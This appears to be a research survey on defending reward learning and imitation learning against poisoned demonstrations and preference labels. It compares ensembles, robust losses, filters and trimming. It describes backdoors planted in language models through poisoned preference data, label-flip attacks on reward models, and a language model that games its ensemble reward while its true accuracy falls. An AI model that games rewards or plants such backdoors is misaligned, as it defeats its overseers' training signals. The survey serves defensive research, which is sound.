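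The designer therefore needs an outside check, such as people who watch simulated runs and rate them. If a rater gives a run −8 and every member gives it 2, either the rater or the members could be wrong. With only one rater, the designer can't distinguish the rater's random errors from errors shared by all the members, so the paper proposes two independent raters. The designer multiplies the members' discrepancy from one rater by their discrepancy from the other and averages the result over many runs, with any constant offset removed. The raters' errors cancel on average, leaving the members' errors.

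This check can require many ratings. In the paper's test on maths problems, 80 pairs of responses were too few to give a useful guarantee, and about 100,000 would have been needed. A smaller check could still reveal a large mistake, such as a preference for walking on ice.

Designers can also reduce the dependence by using different pretrained models or giving some members a different feature list. This makes the rewards harder to compare, and models from different families can still share errors, as Kohli found.

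### The agent seeks out errors in the combined reward

A reward function can be accurate almost everywhere and still produce a bad policy, because an agent that maximises it looks for the highest scores, including those that are high by mistake. The more options the agent considers, the larger the error it is likely to find.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* gives an upper limit for an agent that picks the best of $K$ candidates by their mean score. If errors follow a bell curve and average zero, the chosen candidate's score exceeds its true value by at most

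$$\sqrt{2v\ln K}$$

on average, where $v$ is the variance of the error in the mean. For 25 members whose individual errors have a standard deviation of one point, the limits are:

| Candidates considered | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 points | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 2.4 points |

The formula applies to a limited search in which the errors stay as predictable as they were at the start. An agent that keeps changing its behaviour in response to the reward may reach states where the errors are much larger.

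Several experiments show this happening without an attacker. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned to solve maths problems using the combined judgements of several evaluator models as its reward. Its accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the reward kept rising, much as happened with a single evaluator.

#### Retraining from a learned reward

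In the two-room grid that McKinney and colleagues used, averaging five learned rewards prevented the failures that a single one sometimes caused. The agent that collected the data could behave well despite errors in the reward, because it mostly stayed in the inner room, where the data was. A new agent planned from scratch on the finished reward and could go straight to squares in the outer room whose learned reward was too high.

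These errors were accidental, and the members' false peaks partly cancelled because they differed in location or height. An attacker could try to make several contaminated members give the same square a high score.

McKinney and colleagues also tested a simulated running robot. When the original agent trained for longer between rounds of data collection, it earned more, but new agents trained on the learned reward earned less. The data from the longest runs consisted mostly of good behaviour, which may have left the reward model with too little evidence about poor behaviour to guide a new agent. Expert demonstrations could cause the same problem, since experts seldom record poor runs. The effect didn't appear in a simpler 10 × 10 grid.

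The closest evidence from IRL comes from *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024). Many modern IRL algorithms save computation by alternating small updates to the reward and the policy, so they never train an agent from scratch on the final reward. *EvIL* reports that agents trained from scratch on these rewards were often far weaker than the expert, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from. MaxEnt IRL should be less prone to this, because it recomputes the policy in full each time the weights change.

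Combining an ensemble of reward models with random resets of the policy and a more stable training objective improved the results. Because these changes were made together, the improvement can't be credited to the ensemble alone. The experiments included no malicious demonstrations.

#### A small attack and a large search

Optimisation can make a minority of contaminated members more dangerous. Suppose an environment has 10,000 states that no honest demonstration covers, and each clean member has an independent 10% chance of wrongly scoring any one of them above the goal. With 25 clean members, the median is wrong about a state only if at least 13 members make the mistake there. The chance of this happening in at least one of the 10,000 states is about 0.2%.

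If four of the 25 members are contaminated and score every uncovered state above the goal, only nine of the 21 clean members have to make the same mistake to create a false peak. The chance of at least one false peak then rises to about 60%. An agent that plans over the whole environment would find it, even though a random inspection of the states would almost certainly miss it. If the clean members' errors were correlated, false peaks would be more likely even without an attacker.

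#### Signs and partial remedies

The clearest sign of such a failure is that the combined reward keeps rising while an outside measure of performance falls. The outside measure must not share the ensemble's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their language models with a reward model trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, and with a separate language model not trained on that data. They found more cases in which further training made the responses worse when they used the separate model.

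Another sign is an agent that spends much of its time in states that few demonstrations cover. The designer can discourage this by penalising the agent for leaving the covered states. Language-model training often uses a similar penalty for moving away from the original model, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that this penalty works well with ensembles. In IRL, however, a strong penalty would prevent the agent from planning sensible routes through unfamiliar states.

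Designers can also subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the members disagree. This lowers falsely high rewards that only some members give, but has no effect on errors that all members share. The penalty also lets a contaminated member make a good route look risky by giving it an extreme score.

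## Testing the ensemble against an attacker

The published experiment closest to an attack on the proposed defence uses language models. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker altered about 10% of a set of preference comparisons. They then compared one model trained on the whole set with 20 models that were each trained on a separate part and voted on every token.

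The altered comparisons plant a backdoor. Their preferred responses mention a chosen target (immigration, Trump, Starbucks or Tesla), and a fixed question at the end of a prompt acts as the trigger. Attack success is the rate at which the poisoned system mentions the target when the trigger is present, minus the rate for a system trained on clean data. The results for OLMo-1B, the smallest of the three models, were:

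| Target | One model, temperature 0.25 | Vote of 20, temperature 0.25 | One model, temperature 0.8 | Vote of 20, temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 9.1% | 0.0% | 15.7% | 0.0% |
| Trump | 35.7% | 1.5% | 47.0% | 1.9% |
| Starbucks | 24.3% | 1.6% | 37.1% | 3.0% |
| Tesla | 34.2% | 2.8% | 48.9% | 5.7% |

The other two models followed the same pattern. Attack success against a single Qwen1.5-4B ranged from 8.9% to 40.5%, but with the vote it never exceeded 3.7%. Gemma2-2B resisted the attack fairly well on its own, with rates of 1.3% to 13.3%, and the vote kept them below 1.6%. The vote did better than a single model in all 24 comparisons.

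Twenty models need about 20 times the computation of one. The paper gives no response times for this experiment, but its 500-model test took 0.3 seconds per model. At that rate, 20 models run one after another would take six seconds.

### Why the attack failed against the vote

The worst-case certificate can't explain these results. A vote of 20 members is guaranteed to withstand at most nine changed comparisons, and here the attacker changed a tenth of the dataset. If the data were split at random, even a part with only 100 comparisons would have about a 1 in 38,000 chance of containing no poisoned ones. Each member processed 16,000 to 20,000 comparisons, counting repeats, so the actual parts were probably much larger, and every member was almost certainly trained on some poisoned comparisons.

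Voting might still have stopped the attack if each member mentioned the target only some of the time. Suppose a response contains a single point at which the model either mentions Trump or doesn't, and each of the 20 members mentions him independently with the single model's probability of 35.7%. At least 11 members would then mention him about 6% of the time. For Tesla at the higher temperature, the same calculation lowers the rate from 48.9% to only 37%, but the measured rate was 5.7%. Under these assumptions, voting explains part of the drop, and the members must also have been less affected by the attack than the single model.

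Suppose instead that each response has ten points where the model could mention Tesla, and that it does so with a probability of 6.5% at each. The chance of at least one mention is still about 49%. But 11 members would almost never agree on a mention at any one point, so voting alone could remove the whole effect. The published rates are consistent with either explanation.

The members also had less training. The single model was trained for 5,000 updates on the full dataset, and each member for 250 on its own part. This kept the total computation equal, but each member had only a twentieth as many updates to learn the backdoor or anything else. Testing one member alone would have shown how much of the protection came from the smaller training sets, but Ghitu and Wicker don't report that control.

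A third possibility is that the vote produced blander text. In a separate experiment on voting over five-token phrases, they noticed that later phrases tended to become stock answers and refusals, and that small parts made this worse. A system that declines to answer won't mention Tesla, just as an IRL agent that stands still won't fall off a cliff. The attack experiment also measured how often each system mentioned the target without the trigger, but this doesn't show whether the ensemble's answers were still useful.

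The experiment left out several steps of the proposed defence. Its models were trained by direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a language model to favour the preferred responses without fitting a separate reward model. The members therefore had no rewards to standardise or combine, and no agent searched a combined reward for errors. The attack was also a backdoor, which takes effect only when a trigger is present, whereas Alipanah's malicious demonstrations lower the learned penalty for a hazard in every run.

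### A backdoor that survived the vote

An experiment on images shows that splitting the data can also fail almost completely. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* tested a backdoor on the dataset of nearly 1.3 million small images. The attacker put a black square in the centre of some training images and changed their labels to a chosen category. Attack success is the share of test images that the system assigns to that category when they have the same square.

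| Size of the square | Poisoned images | Average per part, with 16 parts | One model | Vote of 3 | Vote of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 2 | 70.3% | 54.2% | 22.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 8 | 95.0% | 90.8% | 83.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 1,281 | 80 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| 1 pixel | 1,281 | 80 | 67.4% | 15.5% | 0.4% |
| 1 pixel | 3,843 | 240 | 80.9% | 75.0% | 2.1% |

When the attacker put the large square on 1,281 images, only 0.1% of the data, an ensemble of 16 members gave almost no protection. The vote almost eliminated the attack when the same number of images carried the single-pixel square. In both cases, every part of the data almost certainly contained poisoned images.

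The paper attributes the difference to what it calls poisoning overfitting. An attack shows this effect if it becomes less successful when the training set shrinks but the poisoned share stays the same. A network that sees only a few poisoned images may memorise them without learning the rule that a black square means the chosen category. Splitting the data then weakens the attack by giving each member fewer examples of the rule. The large square is so easy to learn that 80 examples are enough.

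For the single-pixel square, the number of poisoned images per member seems to matter more than their share. When a dataset with 3,843 poisoned images is split into three parts, each member receives about 1,281 of them, and the attack succeeds 75% of the time. Against a single model trained on the full dataset with 1,281 poisoned images, it succeeds 67% of the time, although the poisoned share is a third as large. Souly and colleagues similarly found that a backdoor in a language model takes a nearly constant number of documents.

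Under attack, this experiment also compares the single model only with whole ensembles, so it doesn't isolate the effect of small training sets. That effect can be measured on clean images, where a single model trained on all the data classified 52.5% correctly and a model trained on one sixteenth of the data classified 10.9%. Combining 16 such models by vote raised accuracy to 18.3%, which recovered less than a fifth of the accuracy lost by splitting the data.

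Poisoning overfitting gives a reason to doubt that the language-model result carries over to MaxEnt IRL, where the damage depends on the share of malicious demonstrations rather than their number. If an attacker supplies 100 of 1,000 demonstrations and the designer splits them at random into 20 parts of 50, each part contains about five malicious ones. Each member's feature average then shifts, on average, as far as a single learner's would. The members should learn roughly the same corrupted reward, so taking their median should change little. The image paper makes the general point that aggregation adds no robustness beyond its certificate against an attack whose success depends only on the poisoned percentage.

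Neural-network rewards might behave more like the image classifiers, because a network can memorise a few odd runs without changing its reward elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured this for demonstrations.

### Attack tests in reward and imitation learning

Attack tests of subset ensembles in imitation learning or reward learning appear to be rare, if any exist. The main results in *COPA*, the closest method for logged runs, come from certificates rather than attacks. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models against ensembles of reward models, but without an attacker. Their results suggest that using the median lowers reward little, if at all, on clean data. At one strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, the final reward was 2.154 with the median and 2.148 with the mean. At a weaker penalty, it was 2.466 with the median and 2.562 with the mean. However,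 all the members of their ensembles learned from the same comparisons. Members trained on separate parts of the data would probably disagree more, which would widen the gap between the median and the mean.

Research on attacking single reward models is more developed. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) let an attacker reverse a small share of the labels so that the learned reward ranks a chosen outcome above or below others. Reversing 0.3% of the labels gave the attack a success rate of nearly 100% on a dataset of safe and unsafe language-model responses. On Atari games, the best attack had a success rate of nearly 50% with 5% of the labels reversed. They also tried four defences, but none was a subset ensemble.

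The best attack varied from task to task. A simple rule that reversed the labels on the comparisons most similar to the target often matched an optimisation that needed far more computation, and sometimes beat it. A defence that stops one attack in testing may therefore fail against another that needs less computation.

The second is that an attack can fail even when the model is vulnerable. On simulated robots, one published form of the optimisation had a success rate close to zero. Wu and colleagues think it was too sensitive to the random starting weights of the victim's network, which the attacker couldn't know. A version designed to work across many starting weights was much more successful. If they had tried only the first version, an undefended reward model would have looked robust. An ensemble adds more things for an attacker to guess wrongly, such as which part each example will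 go to, so a failed attack on it is weak evidence of robustness unless the attacker planned for these unknowns.

The attacks hardly reduced the reward models' accuracy on ordinary test comparisons, so a designer who checked a learned reward only against held-out examples would probably miss the attacks. The success rates on robots and games measure the attacks' effect on the learned reward, not on the behaviour of an agent trained with it, so a test for demonstrations has to train the agent and measure its true return.

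### A test for demonstrations

The two grids from Alipanah's thesis, CliffWorld and Four Rooms, are a sensible place to test the defence, because their true rewards are known and MaxEnt IRL is vulnerable there. The test would compare four learners on the same datasets:

- a single learner trained on all the demonstrations
- a single learner trained on one part
- an ensemble that takes the mean of the members' standardised rewards
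- an ensemble that takes their median

The second learner is the control missing from the language-model experiment. It requires no extra runs of IRL, because the two ensembles already need a reward from every part. With 20 parts, each dataset requires 21 runs of IRL, followed by a planning run for each combined reward. If the rewards were neural networks, it would be useful to add a fifth learner that combines the rewards of 20 networks trained on all the data from different random starting points. This would show the effect of aggregation without splitting. MaxEnt IRL with fixed features doesn't need this control, because it would learn nearly the same reward every time.

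The size of the dataset matters as much as the share of malicious runs. With 20 parts, the clean members are guaranteed to outnumber the contaminated ones only if there are at most nine malicious demonstrations. These conditions separate the situations in which the defence should and shouldn't work:

| Demonstrations | Malicious | Contaminated members | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | None | Shows what splitting costs |
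| 100 | 9 | At most 9 of 20 | The median should help, if five runs are enough to learn from |
| 1,000 | 9 | At most 9 of 20 | Little damage to prevent |
| 1,000 | 100 | Practically all | The median should do about as badly as the single learner |

If the near-linear trend in CliffWorld holds, an undefended learner would lose about nine points with nine malicious runs in 100, and less than one point with nine in 1,000. The second row is therefore the main test. Repeating it with nine random runs instead of malicious ones would show whether the ensemble resists deliberate attacks or only removes noise.

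The test needs two attackers with the same number of runs and the same limit $\varepsilon$ on how far those runs may stray from the expert's. They differ only in what they know:

| Knowledge | Unaware attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, true reward and expert's policy | Yes | Yes |
| The honest demonstrations | No | Yes |
| Number of parts, standardisation and consensus rule | No | Yes |
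| The part each run will go to | No | In one version of the test |

Running the adaptive attacker with and without the last item would show how much an unpredictable hash contributes. Since the best attack varies between tasks, each attacker should also try several methods, and the reported result should be the most damaging one.

#### What to measure

The main measure is the average return under the true reward, but this can hide rare disasters because a reward maximiser tends to fail all at once. In the six-square grid, if 29 agents take the safe route and earn 3 points each, and one crosses the cliff and earns −35, the average is still 1.7. The test should therefore also report the worst return across datasets and attack methods. Thirty datasets, the number of seeds Alipanah used in CliffWorld, may be too few for this, because even if none of 30 agents fails, the true failure rate could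 still be nearly 10%.

The next measure is the loss on clean data, which is the single learner's return minus the ensemble's when every demonstration is honest. Small losses are hard to detect. If returns vary between datasets with a standard deviation of 10 points, comparing two separate groups of 30 datasets gives a margin of error of about five points. Narrowing the margin to two points takes about 190 datasets per group, though fewer may be enough if all the learners use the same datasets.

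The last measure is how often the members' votes are too close to certify. MaxEnt IRL produces a policy for each member, so the designer can count the members' preferred actions in every state the agent visits. With 20 members and a budget of nine, only a unanimous vote can be certified. The designer can also use the counts to check the code. If an attack within the certified budget changes the outcome of a certified vote, the implementation has a bug, such as a hash that depends on the other runs.

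An action without a certificate may still be hard to change. *COPA* proves that the certificate for a plain vote in a single state is as strong as it can be without further assumptions, because for some learning algorithm one change beyond the certified budget would alter the action. Real learners may resist many more changes. The gap between the certified budget and the smallest successful attack would show how cautious the certificate is for MaxEnt IRL.

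#### How to read the results

The defence passes if the median ensemble earns clearly more than the single learner trained on all the data, both on average and in the worst case, when nine in 100 runs are malicious and the attacker is adaptive. The ensemble should also beat the learner trained on one part of the data. If that learner does as well, the smaller training set provides the protection and the other 19 members are unnecessary. If the mean does as well as the median, limiting the scale of the rewards was probably enough.

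Two results would be strong evidence against the defence. The median ensemble might lose as much as the single learner even though most of its members are clean, which could happen if members trained on five runs disagree too much. Or the ensemble might protect only against the unaware attacker.

A large loss on clean data could also make the defence not worth using. Suppose splitting lowers the return by two points when there is no attack and raises it by six when there is one. The ensemble then raises the average return only if more than a quarter of datasets contain an attack, although a designer who cares mostly about avoiding disasters might use it even if attacks are rarer. The defence could well not be worth using in Four Rooms, because the attack does less damage there and each member has more to learn from its few runs.

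The condition with 100 malicious runs in 1,000 tests the explanation as well as the defence. If the median does much better than the single learner there, the argument from the malicious share is incomplete, and the language-model result may also apply to demonstrations. If it doesn't, an ensemble for MaxEnt IRL probably offers little protection beyond its worst-case budget.

Preference data could provide a larger test of the clean-majority argument if the poison came from a few people. The safety dataset that Wu and colleagues used contains about 330,000 question-and-answer pairs from 70 annotators, so four malicious annotators could supply nearly 6% of it. A random split would spread their work over every part, but dividing the data into nine parts and keeping each annotator's work in one part would leave at least five parts clean, with an average of nearly 37,000 pairs per part.

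## Filtering and robust estimation as alternatives

Other defences train a single model instead of splitting the data among several, as an ensemble does. They change the training loss, discard suspicious data, or limit how much any one example can affect the result. Most published versions are for methods that copy actions or learn from preferences, so only part of the evidence applies to IRL.

### A median inside the training objective

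Behavioural cloning usually picks the policy $\pi$ with the lowest average loss over all recorded state-action pairs $(s, a)$. A pair's loss is $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is large when the policy gives the recorded action a low probability, so a few absurd actions can dominate the average.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, replace this average with a median of means. Their method, Robust Behavior Cloning, splits the pairs at random into $M$ batches of $b$ pairs and calculates the average loss on each batch $B_j$:

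$$\ell_j(\pi) = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{(s,a)\in B_j} -\log \pi(a\mid s).$$

The simplest version minimises the median of these averages. If five batches have losses of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 9, the mean is 2.2 but the median is 0.5. The version with a proof compares the policy with a rival, $\pi'$, on every batch:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_\pi \max_{\pi'} \operatorname{median}_{j}\big(\ell_j(\pi) - \ell_j(\pi')\big).$$

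Each training step draws new batches, finds the one with the median difference and updates both policies on that batch alone. Over many steps, the policy can learn from the whole dataset.

If a share $\epsilon$ of the pairs is corrupted, the batch size must be at most $1/(3\epsilon)$ so that the corrupted pairs reach no more than a third of the batches. This resembles the limit on the size of an ensemble's parts, but it does less harm because a batch only has to produce one number, while a part has to contain enough data to train a member.

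In the 2022 experiments, the training data for four simulated robots held 60,000 pairs, and up to 20% of the actions were extreme or random values. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, ordinary behavioural cloning failed drastically. The robust version did nearly as well as cloning from clean data at every corruption level up to 20%, and took a similar time to train. When 15% of the data was corrupt, ordinary cloning still failed even with more data. But the experiments corrupted individual pairs at random, while Alipanah's attacker plans whole runs to mislead the learner.

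The theoretical guarantee is also limited. It bounds the distance between the learned policy and the expert's, but part of the bound is proportional to the corrupted share of the data and doesn't shrink with more data. The bound also averages over the states that the expert visits, so it gives little assurance about behaviour at the edge of a cliff if only malicious runs go there.

A designer could apply the same median to batches of whole demonstrations in MaxEnt IRL, which also minimises an average negative log-likelihood. If ten of 100 demonstrations were malicious, at least 23 of 33 batches of three would be clean. If every honest run takes the safe route, the median comes from a clean batch, so the attack has no effect. An ensemble would need at least 21 members to keep a clean majority. The batches could share planning computations, so the robust version should take far less computation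 than 21 runs of IRL.

The median can also discard rare honest evidence. If only five of the 100 runs make a detour around a patch of ice, at least 28 of the 33 batches contain no detour. The learner would then tend to ignore the ice, just as an ensemble does when too few of its members were trained on the detours.

### A weight for each demonstration

Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, learn how much to trust each run. Their method gives demonstration $d$ a weight $w_d$ between 0 and 1 and solves

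$$\min_{w}\max_{\pi} \sum_d w_d\, H_d(\pi), \qquad \sum_d w_d = M,$$

where $H_d(\pi)$ measures the policy's entropy, or randomness, in the states of demonstration $d$. The policy also has to match the weighted demonstrations' average features. $M$ is the number of demonstrations the designer trusts, without knowing which ones they are.

The method favours demonstrations that agree with each other. Suppose three runs pass through the same square, where two go up and one steps towards the cliff. A policy that matches all three has an entropy of 0.92 bits there. Leaving out the step towards the cliff reduces this to zero, while leaving out one of the upward steps raises it to 1 bit.

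In a 5 × 5 grid, the method gave all the weight to two correct demonstrations and none to the adversarial ones, but the policy's accuracy was still only 83%, compared with 100% without adversarial demonstrations. On two standard control tasks, a car that has to climb a hill and a two-link pendulum, the method maintained its performance until adversarial demonstrations outnumbered correct ones. It then behaved almost randomly, as did the methods it was compared with.

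In *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*, Hussein, Crowe and colleagues created the adversarial runs by replacing the expert's actions with wrong ones, which made the attacks easy to detect. A malicious run that agrees with the expert almost everywhere would add little entropy, so it could be harder to detect. The optimisation may also miss the best set of weights.

The method assumes that the designer knows $M$, and a cautiously low guess can make an attack easier. If $M$ is 10 and an attacker submits 10 identical runs, the method could give all the weight to those runs, because they agree perfectly while honest demonstrations vary a little. $M$ should therefore be larger than the number of demonstrations the attacker can submit, but no larger than the number of honest ones.

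This method is the closest to MaxEnt IRL among the methods for demonstrations. Hussein and colleagues describe their feature matching as a special case of MaxEnt IRL in which the learned policy visits the same states as the expert. They say the weighting could be extended to the general case.

### Keeping the good parts of a run

A malicious run may contain useful behaviour before it goes wrong. Dasgupta (2023), in *Divide and Repair*, splits each run into two or three equal parts and tries to keep the good ones. A classifier compares each part with runs known to be clean, using two measures:

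- how often the two runs take the same actions in the same states
- the Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart two paths get when followed from start to finish in order

The method can still accept a part that the classifier rejects if its reward is close to that of a clean run. This protects good runs that take an unfamiliar route. The agent learns a separate policy for each part of the task and switches between them.

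The classifier correctly classified 75% of whole runs, 69% of halves and 71% of thirds, and it accepted fewer than 10% of the adversarial ones. The table shows some results for LunarLander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. Here the attacker altered actions towards the end of each run.

| Runs altered | Actions altered in each | Halves kept | Median reward before repair | Median reward after repair |
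|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | Both | 272.6 | 272.6 |
| 60% | 30% | First | 144.3 | 277.4 |
| 60% | 60% | First | −17.2 | 269.7 |
| 60% | 90% | Neither | −99.9 | 268.8 |
| 90% | 60% | First | −49.1 | 261.8 |
| 90% | 90% | Neither | −528.2 | 268.8 |

The reward was 268.8 whenever the method rejected both halves, presumably because the agent then learned only from the clean runs. Keeping one half raised or lowered the reward by less than nine points. When runs were split into thirds, the reward was 255.5 if the method rejected all three parts and between 271 and 276 if it kept one. Most of the recovery therefore seems to come from the clean runs, not from repairing the others.

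The method also needs the true reward function to keep usable runs that look unfamiliar, but a designer who uses IRL doesn't have that function. Without that check, the classifier rejected at least half of the usable data when 30% of the runs were altered, although this made little difference to the final reward. Dasgupta expects attackers to design new runs that evade the classifier.

Alipanah considered filtering runs by their trajectory embeddings, which summarise each run as a list of numbers. The embeddings separated malicious data clearly in Four Rooms but poorly in CliffWorld. The filter would therefore be least reliable in the grid where the attack did the most damage. Runs in CliffWorld last ten steps instead of 50, which may give a filter less information.

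### Limiting the influence of each comparison

In preference learning, the designer can limit the effect of wrong labels without first identifying them. One approach, sparse-outlier estimation, assumes that only a few labels are wrong. It gives each comparison an adjustable offset $o_i$ and adds a penalty for using it:

$$\min_{r,o}\sum_i \Big[-\log\sigma\big(r(A_i)-r(B_i)+o_i\big)+\lambda|o_i|\Big].$$

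Here $A_i$ is the response that the label prefers. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the offset stays at zero unless the learned scores give the recorded label a probability below 40%. A label that contradicts the rest of the data would normally pull on the scores with a strength of nearly 1, and the offset limits this to 0.6. But a false label on a close comparison pulls with a strength of only about 0.5, so the offset does nothing. An attacker could avoid the defence by reversing many close comparisons.

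#### Removing the comparisons that could do most harm

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) removes the comparisons whose labels would do the most damage if reversed, whether or not anyone has reversed them. The analysis covers language models that choose between responses using fixed features and adjustable weights.

For comparison $i$, let $v_i$ be the preferred response's features minus the other response's. The comparison changes the weights through its gradient, $\beta(\sigma(z_i)-1)v_i$, where $z_i$ measures how strongly the model favours the recorded choice and $\beta$ is a constant. If an attacker reverses the label, the gradient becomes $\beta\sigma(z_i)v_i$, which differs from the original by $\beta v_i$ whatever the current weights. The designer can therefore calculate each comparison's possible impact, $s_i = \beta\lVert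 v_i\rVert$, before training. Reversing a label changes only the sign of $v_i$, so an attacker can't lower $s_i$ by doing it.

Trim-K removes the $K$ comparisons with the highest impact, where $K$ is at least the number of labels an attacker could reverse. A softer version reduces their weight instead. Suppose $K = 100$ and there are 1,000 comparisons, of which 100 have an impact of 2 and the rest 0.5. By reversing labels, an attacker can shift the average gradient by at most 0.2 without a defence, and by at most $100 \times 0.5/900 \approx 0.06$ after trimming.

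Removing honest data also shifts the gradient, and the paper's simple formula allows up to 0.25 for this. The guaranteed limit on the total shift is then 0.31, which is worse than the limit with no defence. The same is true for any set of impacts, because the allowance for removing data is always at least as large as the original limit on the attack. In practice, trimming can still help if the removed comparisons provide much the same training signal as the rest.

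The experiments used 160,000 human comparisons, with 30% of the labels reversed. The error is the divergence between the learned policy and one trained on clean data, so zero means the two are identical. When the attack targeted the highest-impact comparisons, which is the attack that suits the defence best, trimming reduced the error from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack designed to produce a chosen policy, trimming reduced the error only from 0.130 to 0.118, with both learners using the same regularisation.

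Yang and colleagues also found that the defence could do more harm than the attack at smaller attack budgets. The guarantee fails if $K$ is too low, and the method wastes clean data if $K$ is too high. Their results for more flexible models are preliminary.

Trim-K would be weaker against malicious demonstrations because the attacker controls the whole demonstration, including its features, and could keep its impact just below the cutoff. Discarding extreme demonstrations would still limit how far each remaining one can differ from the expert's, which limits the damage in MaxEnt IRL.

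A score that helps a designer remove bad comparisons can also help an attacker. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model's internal features to score comparisons by how much they matter for safety. Removing a few of the lowest-scoring comparisons improved the reward model's safety, while reversing the labels of a few of the highest-scoring ones greatly reduced it. The reversed labels hardly affected the model's performance on ordinary chat, so a general test might not reveal the attack.

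#### An attacker who watches the model learn

Some systems keep learning from new feedback, so an attacker can see how the model responds before choosing the next malicious example. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) treats the attacker's choices as a reinforcement learning problem. The state $\theta$ is the model's current weights, the action $z$ is a malicious example, and the reward $\ell(\theta)$ is the harm to the model.

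They prove that the attacker's long-run average reward can't exceed

$$\sup_{\theta,z}\Big(\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta)\Big),$$

where $\theta'$ is the model after its next update and $\lambda$ is any function the designer chooses. The argument resembles reward shaping. Over a long run, the $\lambda$ terms at successive steps cancel, so they don't change the average harm. That average can't be higher than the worst single step. The designer looks for the $\lambda$ that makes this limit as low as possible, then uses the result to choose a learning rate and a strength of regularisation.

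Bose and colleagues tested the method on images and on a linear reward model that scores how helpful language-model responses are. In the image tests, 1% to 5% of the data was malicious, and every attack they tried did less harm than the certificate's upper bound. Poor training settings made the model much more vulnerable. Bose and colleagues left end-to-end training of neural networks to future work.

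Their certificate also assumes that each new example has the same small chance of being malicious, so it doesn't cover an attacker who submits a burst of malicious examples. Calculating it requires knowing what clean data look like, which the designer has to estimate from similar datasets. An ensemble's vote-margin certificate requires neither. It covers an attacker who watches the model, provided the honest contributors don't change their demonstrations in response.

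### Choosing between the methods

The table compares the methods as a designer might use them with demonstrations or preferences.

| Method | Data for each model | Computation | Guarantee | Attacker who imitates honest data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | One part | One training run per member | The output stays the same within the certified budget | Covered |
| Robust Behavior Cloning | All pairs | Close to one ordinary run | Approximate, in states the expert visits | Covered, but only in those states |
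| Entropy weighting | All runs, with learned weights | One optimisation, which may miss the best answer | None against arbitrary attacks | Likely to succeed |
| Divide and Repair | Clean runs and accepted parts | A classifier and a policy for each part | None without the true reward | Likely to succeed |
| Trim-K | All but $K$ comparisons | One run | Limits the change in a model with fixed features | Covered if the attacker only reverses labels |
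| Online certificate | All examples | One run and a separate calculation | Limits average harm to a linear model | Covered if malicious examples arrive at random |

An ensemble makes the most sense when the designer needs an exact certificate and has plenty of demonstrations. If there are only 100 demonstrations, each member needs 20, and the attacker could supply 10, a robust training objective is the better choice, although its guarantee is weaker.

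### When verified demonstrations are worth more

A verified demonstration is one whose source and content the designer can vouch for, such as a run recorded by the designer's own staff. A few of these can help more than adding members to the ensemble.

Suppose the designer has 100 unverified demonstrations, divided into 20 parts of five, and can record ten verified ones. Using the verified ones to create two more parts would raise the number of malicious demonstrations the ensemble withstands from nine to ten. The designer could instead give all ten to every member. The ensemble would still withstand nine, but each member would learn from 15 demonstrations instead of five, so a single malicious demonstration would make up 7% of a member's data instead of 20%.

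Sharing the verified runs among all ensemble members doesn't weaken the vote-margin certificate, because the attacker can't change those runs. However, an honest mistake in them would affect every member.

Verified demonstrations are especially useful for a known hazard. In the earlier example, only five of 25 members had learned about the ice. Adding another member would not help, but sharing one verified detour with all 25 would give each of them some evidence of the ice.

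If the verified set is large enough to train a good agent by itself, the designer may not need the other demonstrations. The LunarLander results suggest that this can happen in a simple task. Unverified data is more useful when it covers situations that the verified runs don't, but the verified runs also offer the least protection in those situations.

Checking existing runs can also help set the attack budget. If reviewers check 30 random runs and find none malicious, the designer can be about 95% confident that the malicious share is below 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 checks. This works only if reviewers can recognise a malicious run, which is difficult when the attacker stays close to the expert's behaviour.

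### Combining a filter with an ensemble

A filter can remove crude attacks before the designer splits the data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 demonstrations are malicious, and an ensemble with 20 members is guaranteed to tolerate up to nine. The guarantee holds if the filter misses 8% of the malicious demonstrations, leaving eight, but not if it misses 10%, leaving ten. An adaptive attacker could get many more past the filter, so the designer should decide how many the ensemble must tolerate without assuming that the filter works.

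Like the rule that assigns runs to parts, the filter must judge each run separately, using a fixed rule or verified examples. Entropy weighting compares runs with each other, so the designer can use it only within each part, and a part of five runs allows few comparisons.

Another option is to train each member of the ensemble with a robust objective. Suppose 100 demonstrations are split equally among five members, and each member uses a median over batches of two. By the batch-size rule, each member tolerates three malicious demonstrations. The ensemble tolerates 11, because corrupting a majority of its members takes at least 12, four in each of three members.

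A single robust learner that uses the same batches on all 100 demonstrations tolerates 16 malicious ones. Splitting the data is worthwhile here only if the designer can prove exactly how many malicious demonstrations it takes to change an ensemble member's vote. EnsembleCert does this for changed labels, but Robust Behavior Cloning's guarantee is approximate and does not give an exact number.
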